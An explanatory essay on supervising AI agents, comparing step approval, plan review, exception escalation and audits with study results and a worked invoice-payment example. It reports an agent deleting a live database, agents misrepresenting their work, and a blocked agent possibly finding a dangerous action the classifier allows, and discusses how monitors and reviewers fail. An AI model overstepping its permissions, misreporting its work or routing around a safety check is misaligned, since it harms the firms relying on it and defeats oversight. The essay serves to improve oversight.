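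An interruption rate can't show which interpretation is right. Suppose an experienced user interrupts 90 of 1,000 turns, a rate of 9%, and 60 turns contain a serious mistake. If 45 of her interruptions stop one, she catches three quarters of the serious mistakes. If only five do, she does no better than someone who interrupts at random.

Researchers would need to measure what share of serious mistakes users stop, and whether users stop them before they do harm. To find those mistakes, they could plant harmless errors or trace errors that came to light later. They would have to follow the same people as they gained experience, on tasks of similar difficulty, and analyze sessions with automatic approval separately. The share of mistakes caught should hold steady or rise if supervision becomes better targeted, and fall if people become complacent. Counting clicks and keystrokes wouldn't be enough,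 because in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, people who fixed a hidden mistake spent more of their time not typing than people who missed one (62% against 43%).

Claude Code also often stops on its own to consult the user. In 35% of these stops it offered a choice between approaches, in 13% it asked about a vague request, and in only 11% it asked for approval before acting. These questions are useful, but most are about how to do the job rather than whether an action is safe.

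### Experiments on strategies

*Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of supervising an agent that operates websites. The strategies differed in how they divided work between person and agent and how closely they involved the person. The 48 participants used live websites rather than imagined scenarios.

The agent took problematic actions less often under plan-based strategies, but people's ability to stop such an action once they could see it didn't improve to the same degree. Overall, the choice of strategy affected how many problems people faced more reliably than whether they corrected them. No strategy was best on every subjective measure. The clearest differences were in trust, and they depended on the context.

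Planning therefore seems to work mainly by preventing bad actions, so a firm that introduces plan review still needs a way to stop the ones that occur. Chen and colleagues' qualitative findings suggest that a stop button isn't enough, because whether people stepped in also depended on whether they could tell that a risky moment called for their judgment.

People who watch an agent closely can miss problems elsewhere. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) tested agents on web pages with manipulative designs, such as a preselected paid extra. Human supervision helped avoid more of these designs in 14 of 16 tasks, but people's attention narrowed to the path the agent was taking. A clerk who watches an agent fill in a payment form could likewise miss a warning in another part of the screen.

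How often to check an agent's work is a separate choice. In an experiment Ou describes in a blog post, asking for confirmation at selected points during a task cut completion time by about 14%, and 81% of participants preferred this to confirming only the end result. A check partway through takes time, but it can save more by stopping the agent from building on a mistake.

### What agent products rely on

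Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, examined 21 agent products as they stood in April 2026. All 21 kept a person involved in security. Sixteen let users set boundaries (such as which folders the agent may open), 15 asked for approval during the run, and 14 let users write policies. None relied on a language model alone to judge whether an action was safe.

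Wang and colleagues argue that human involvement must work better than the alternatives, because so many companies settled on it independently. Their stronger argument is that no model, however capable, can infer a preference that its user never expressed and that nothing in the record reveals, so the user has to supply it.

But the number of products with an approval button doesn't measure how well people use it, and Wang and colleagues also criticize current designs. Approval takes the most attention. Boundaries take less but tend to widen, because each click on "always allow" gives the agent another permission and nothing later removes it. Wang and colleagues mention an agent from the software company Replit that deleted a live database in July 2025 because its boundaries let it change live data during development work. Policies written in ordinary language work only if the agent obeys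 them.

Products have moved further towards automation since April. Claude Code's automated check became the default for many users in August. Cursor, which also makes programming agents, describes a similar classifier that blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews. The agent then gets an explanation and can try something safer, so only about 7% of chats lead to an interruption. This saves users a lot of attention, but these figures don't show how many dangerous actions the classifier allowed. An agent that tries alternatives after being blocked may also find a dangerous one that the classifier allows.

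*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as a limited resource and argues that escalating too many cases can reduce safety. Suppose an agent takes 10 dangerous actions a day, and the reviewer can examine 20 cases properly in that time. She recognises 90% of the dangerous actions she examines and 10% of those she skims.

A selective rule sends a human reviewer 20 cases, including eight of the ten dangerous ones, and she stops 7.2 of them on average. A cautious rule sends her 200 cases, including all ten dangerous ones. If she examines 20 at random and skims the rest, she stops 1.8 on average. An attacker could deliberately overload her this way by sending many harmless requests before the fraudulent one.

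### Reporting the choices that matter

An overseer could also get a short report on the choices that matter, with evidence for each. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) developed a method for producing such reports in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*. A program sorts the record of an agent's work into a graph that links each of the agent's actions to the original messages, code or tool results. A language model monitor then reads parts of the graph and lists the decisions that a user should verify.

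They tested eight models as monitors. One test used 100 software projects, each with five changes that contradicted the project's documentation but still passed its existing tests. Developers overlook such mistakes when they treat passing tests as proof that the code is correct. Another test used 100 real sessions in which a user later objected to something the agent did. The monitor received only the part of the session before the objection and had to identify the decision the user would object to.

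The models scored between 0.26 and 0.51, on a scale from 0 to 1, at identifying those decisions from the ordinary record, and between 0.28 and 0.52 with the graph. Seven of the eight improved with the graph, mostly by a modest amount. Even the best monitor would therefore miss much of what users care about.

Sun and colleagues also added their method to Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, for five research tasks adapted from real problems. Codex disclosed the key problem in all five tasks with the added review, compared with none without it. In one task, a check of an outside service had passed only because the program reused an old response. In another, the plan didn't say whether accuracy or recall (the share of true cases found) mattered more, so the agent asked the user, who chose accuracy.

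The five cases were built around known problems, so they show that the method can work but not how often it will. The main experiments also tested models rather than people, so nobody yet knows whether such reports improve an overseer's decisions. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a redesigned record of an agent's work helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but their answers weren't meaningfully more accurate. A report that omits the one bad decision could similarly give a clerk false confidence that all is well.

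Such a report is still a better starting point than the agent's own summary if each item links to a source the agent can't alter. The clerk can then open the email containing the new bank account details instead of just reading that the agent "verified" the account.

### What each form can catch

A firm can ask an overseer to approve each step, review a plan, handle exceptions or audit the work later. These forms of oversight differ in what they can catch and how much attention they take.

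| Form | When | Good at catching | Likely to miss | Attention needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step approval | Before each action | A single action that looks wrong | Harmless-looking steps that add up to a mistake, and things the agent fails to do | High, and grows with the number of actions |
| Plan review | Before the run | A misunderstood goal or a bad general rule | Whatever the agent finds or changes later | One careful reading |
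| Exception-based escalation | During the run, before selected actions | Cases that match a rule or that the software is unsure about | Dangers that look routine | Low while exceptions are rare |
| Later audit | After the run | Omissions, repeated errors and false reports | Nothing in principle, but too late for permanent harm | As much as the firm chooses |

Claude Code users reject plans far more often than permission prompts, but approving a plan doesn't ensure that the agent follows it.

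Escalation depends on selecting the right cases. Software was better than people at choosing which images to delegate because its confidence was well calibrated, but an agent that is confidently wrong won't ask for help. Fixed rules, like those firms use for exception queues, don't depend on the agent's confidence, but someone has to foresee the danger to write them.

An audit can't prevent the first loss, but unlike the other forms of oversight, it shows how often the agent is wrong and which mistakes got past the earlier checks. It also gives overseers the feedback they need to improve.

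People already seem to choose between these forms according to what went wrong. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, people tended to propose changing an agent's permissions after it overstepped its authority, and checking its output by hand after it misrepresented its work. This makes sense, because a permission can stop an agent from deleting a file but not from giving a false account.

### One payment run

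Suppose the invoice agent is about to pay 40 suppliers one invoice each, €24,000 in total. It makes six tool calls per invoice, or 240 altogether. Three things are wrong:

- A fraudster posing as a supplier has emailed new bank details, and the agent is about to send €3,000 to that account.
- The agent is about to pay a €900 invoice that the firm already paid last month.
- Four suppliers have each granted the firm a yearly discount of €300 as a credit note that isn't linked to any order. The agent's instructions mention only invoices, so it ignores the credit notes and pays €1,200 too much.

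If the clerk approves every tool call and spends 20 seconds on each, she needs 80 minutes. If she is still attentive, she will see the change of bank details, and she can stop it if she phones the supplier. The €900 payment will look like all the others unless she remembers the earlier one. The prompts won't include the credit notes, because the agent takes no action on them. Asking her to approve only payments and account changes would cut the time to about 14 minutes, but she still wouldn't see the credit notes.

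Reviewing a one-page plan might take five minutes. If the agent plans to pay every invoice in full, a clerk who knows about the discounts can correct all four payments at once. But if the agent wrote the plan before opening the day's email, the plan can't include the new bank account.

To catch exceptions, the firm's payment system could hold every change of bank details and every payment above what the firm still owes on an order. The clerk would then spend ten minutes phoning the supplier and two minutes on the duplicate. Neither rule covers the credit notes.

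A week later, she could compare all 40 payments with the suppliers' statements. At two minutes each, this would take 80 minutes and reveal all three problems. The genuine suppliers could return €2,100, but the €3,000 would probably be gone.

| Form | Clerk's time | New bank account (€3,000) | Duplicate (€900) | Credit notes (€1,200) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approving every tool call | 80 minutes, plus a phone call | Can stop it | Probably misses it | Misses them |
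| Reviewing the plan | 5 minutes | Misses it | Misses it | Can correct them |
| Handling exceptions | 12 minutes | Stops it | Stops it | Misses them |
| Full audit a week later | 80 minutes | Finds it too late | Finds it, can recover the money | Finds them, can recover the money |

In this example, the most tiring form of oversight isn't the most effective. The clerk could review the plan, handle the exceptions and audit a random ten of the 40 suppliers in 37 minutes, less than half the time it takes to approve every call. These times are only illustrative.

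The small audit is meant to catch problems that nobody foresaw. It has only a 25% chance of including any particular supplier, so it would often miss a one-off error. But if the clerk had overlooked the credit notes in the plan, the audit would have a 70% chance of including at least one of the four suppliers, and a single case would reveal the faulty instruction. The firm could then correct the instruction or add an exception rule. Random audits are therefore much better at finding an agent's repeated mistakes than its rare ones.

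This combination suits repetitive payments better than a two-week dispute with a supplier. In a dispute, the plan may be out of date after the first reply, and most exceptions are hard to define beforehand. The clerk would do better to review the state of the dispute, with the relevant emails in front of her, before each commitment, such as an offer of money or an admission of fault. An audit afterwards could check whether the agent reported the facts correctly, but not whether another offer would have worked better.

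The clerk must also be able to act on what she sees. The Social Science Research Council's summary of fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory lists four requirements for overseeing agents: knowing what the system can do, seeing what it does, being able to control it, and intervening in time. The resulting primer, Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), advises firms to assign oversight only to people with the time, training, authority and expertise to intervene. A firm that gives the clerk 15 minutes per run instead of 37 should have her handle the exceptions first, because the payment to the fraudster is the only one of the three losses it probably can't recover.
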